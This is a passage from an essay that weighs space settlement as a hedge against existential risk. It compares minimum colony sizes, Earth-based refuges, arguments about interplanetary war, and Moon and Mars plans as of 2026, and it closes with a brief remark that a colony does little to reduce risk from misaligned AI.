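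The case for space settlement as a hedge was stronger under Bostrom's 2002 ranking than it is now, since a colony might survive a nanotechnology disaster or nuclear war, the threats at the top of his list. For people who now consider AI the greatest danger, much of the estimated risk comes from the threat a colony helps least against.

### How many people would it take?

A colony that needs spare parts from Earth would outlive the Earth only until something important broke. Estimates of the smallest self-sufficient population differ enormously:

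| Source | Settlers needed |
|---|---|
| Gott | 8 |
| Jean-Marc Salotti, in a 2020 paper | 110 |
| Musk | About a million |

Gott focused mainly on reproduction. His eight colonists would take frozen eggs and sperm to add genetic variety. With four children per couple, they would have about 8,000 descendants after 300 years. He allowed 50 tons of equipment and supplies for each colonist and 101 tons for spacecraft, a total of 501 tons. By his estimate, NASA could deliver 2,146 tons to Mars in 45 years if it launched as much as it had in the previous 45. He expected radiation to shorten the settlers' lives by about six years, even if they lived ten metres underground.

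Salotti instead asked whether the settlers would have enough working hours to produce what they needed. Musk's figure is the most relevant to the hedge because it allows for something closer to a complete industrial economy. A colony of eight or 110 people could hardly manufacture computer chips, medicines and the machines that make them. It might manage with simpler equipment, but on Mars a failed air supply would kill all the settlers.

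Hawking came to accept that space settlement would take a long time. Before his 2016 BBC Reith Lectures, he said that people would not establish self-sustaining colonies for at least a hundred years, "so we have to be very careful in this period", as Varsity's *Hawking warns that humanity faces disaster from man-made threats* reported. Such colonies would come too late to reduce the risk during the coming century, which many people who study existential risk expect to be the most dangerous.

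### Refuges on Earth

A refuge on Earth could protect people sooner. In 2015 Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra argued that isolated refuges could let some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. A paper quoted in The Dish's *Delaying The Inevitable* (2008) called early space settlement "perhaps the most effective means" of reducing the risk of extinction, but then discussed refuges that would probably be cheaper. Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) counts both colonies and closed systems on Earth as separate reserves of civilisation, with which the planet would no longer be a "single point of failure".

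If a refuge saved humanity from half of the local disasters in the earlier example, it would lower the total risk from 9.8% to 8.9%, half the benefit of a second planet. If it cost a hundredth as much, each dollar would reduce the risk 50 times as much. The refuge could well be that much cheaper, because even after a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact, the Earth would still have water, normal gravity and air that people could filter and breathe. Mars has some ice, but it lacks the other two.

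The astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts that refuges would help, but argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that people could do many of the same things more efficiently in space, and that the Earth's biosphere will always be a single system. He is right about disasters that destroy the planet or leave its surface permanently deadly. Someone who hid from self-replicating machines for five years, for example, would still have to come out. For most other dangers, it is hard to see how a shelter on Mars could be more efficient than one in a mountain, and Ćirković himself notes that people have not seriously colonised Antarctica.

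### Would settlement cause wars?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely. One of his worries, shared by Sagan and Ostro, was that asteroids could be used as weapons. In the earlier example, a second settlement lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points. That benefit would disappear if rivalry between the planets raised the shared risk by the same amount, from 8% to 9.8%.

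Torres objected more broadly in 2018, arguing that people who settled different worlds would gradually become different species, with their own minds, religions and politics. No government could keep order across the distances between them, so each civilisation would fear the others and have reason to attack first. Torres compared this to the state of war that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people would fall into without a sovereign, and expected it to cause enormous suffering.

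Ćirković has several replies:

- People inherited aggression from natural selection, and beings that no longer evolve in this way may lose it.
- War between stars would rarely pay. Defenders would have a huge advantage, and anyone who wanted resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars.
- Some of the weapons Torres imagines are implausible. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take the energy of more than 3,000 Suns converted entirely from matter.
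- Torres's argument is really against diversity, which is likely to increase on Earth anyway. Preventing it would take a repressive government.
- If people stay at home, other intelligent species may settle the galaxy instead, and they might be no kinder.

I find the reply about aggression the least convincing. Selection requires only things that copy themselves with differences and compete for something scarce, as in Hanson's colonisation race, so it can happen without biology. Ćirković answers that the galaxy is too large for much competition, which may be true for a while.

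His point about war between the stars is much better, but it does little to answer Deudney. Ćirković says that Torres wrongly treats all colonisation alike, and that a settlement on Mars would have few of the problems of a galactic empire. Signals between Earth and Mars take minutes, so the two could negotiate and might even share a government. They would also be close enough to attack each other within months. A hedge against extinction requires only a nearby settlement, where the defenders' advantage is smallest.

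### Moon and Mars plans in 2026

Gott allowed 45 years for a Mars colony. Twenty have passed, and nobody has been to Mars. In April 2026 NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon, but nobody has walked on it since 1972. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, with regular deliveries from Earth.

In February 2026 Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to a city on the Moon, which he thought it could build in less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. The Moon is a sensible place to learn to build a settlement, since help is only three days away. But the short trip also makes it a poorer hedge than Mars against a virus with a long incubation period. The Moon also has less water than Mars and almost no carbon or nitrogen in its soil, so it would be harder to make a city there self-sufficient.

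No leading AI safety programme appears to rely on space settlement as a hedge. Researchers work on alignment, monitoring, containment and ways of slowing development, all of which have to succeed on Earth. Many AI developers expect to build superintelligence before any colony could survive without support from Earth. An aligned superintelligence could make settlement far easier, but by then people would already have survived the risk of misaligned AI, the danger a colony helps least against.
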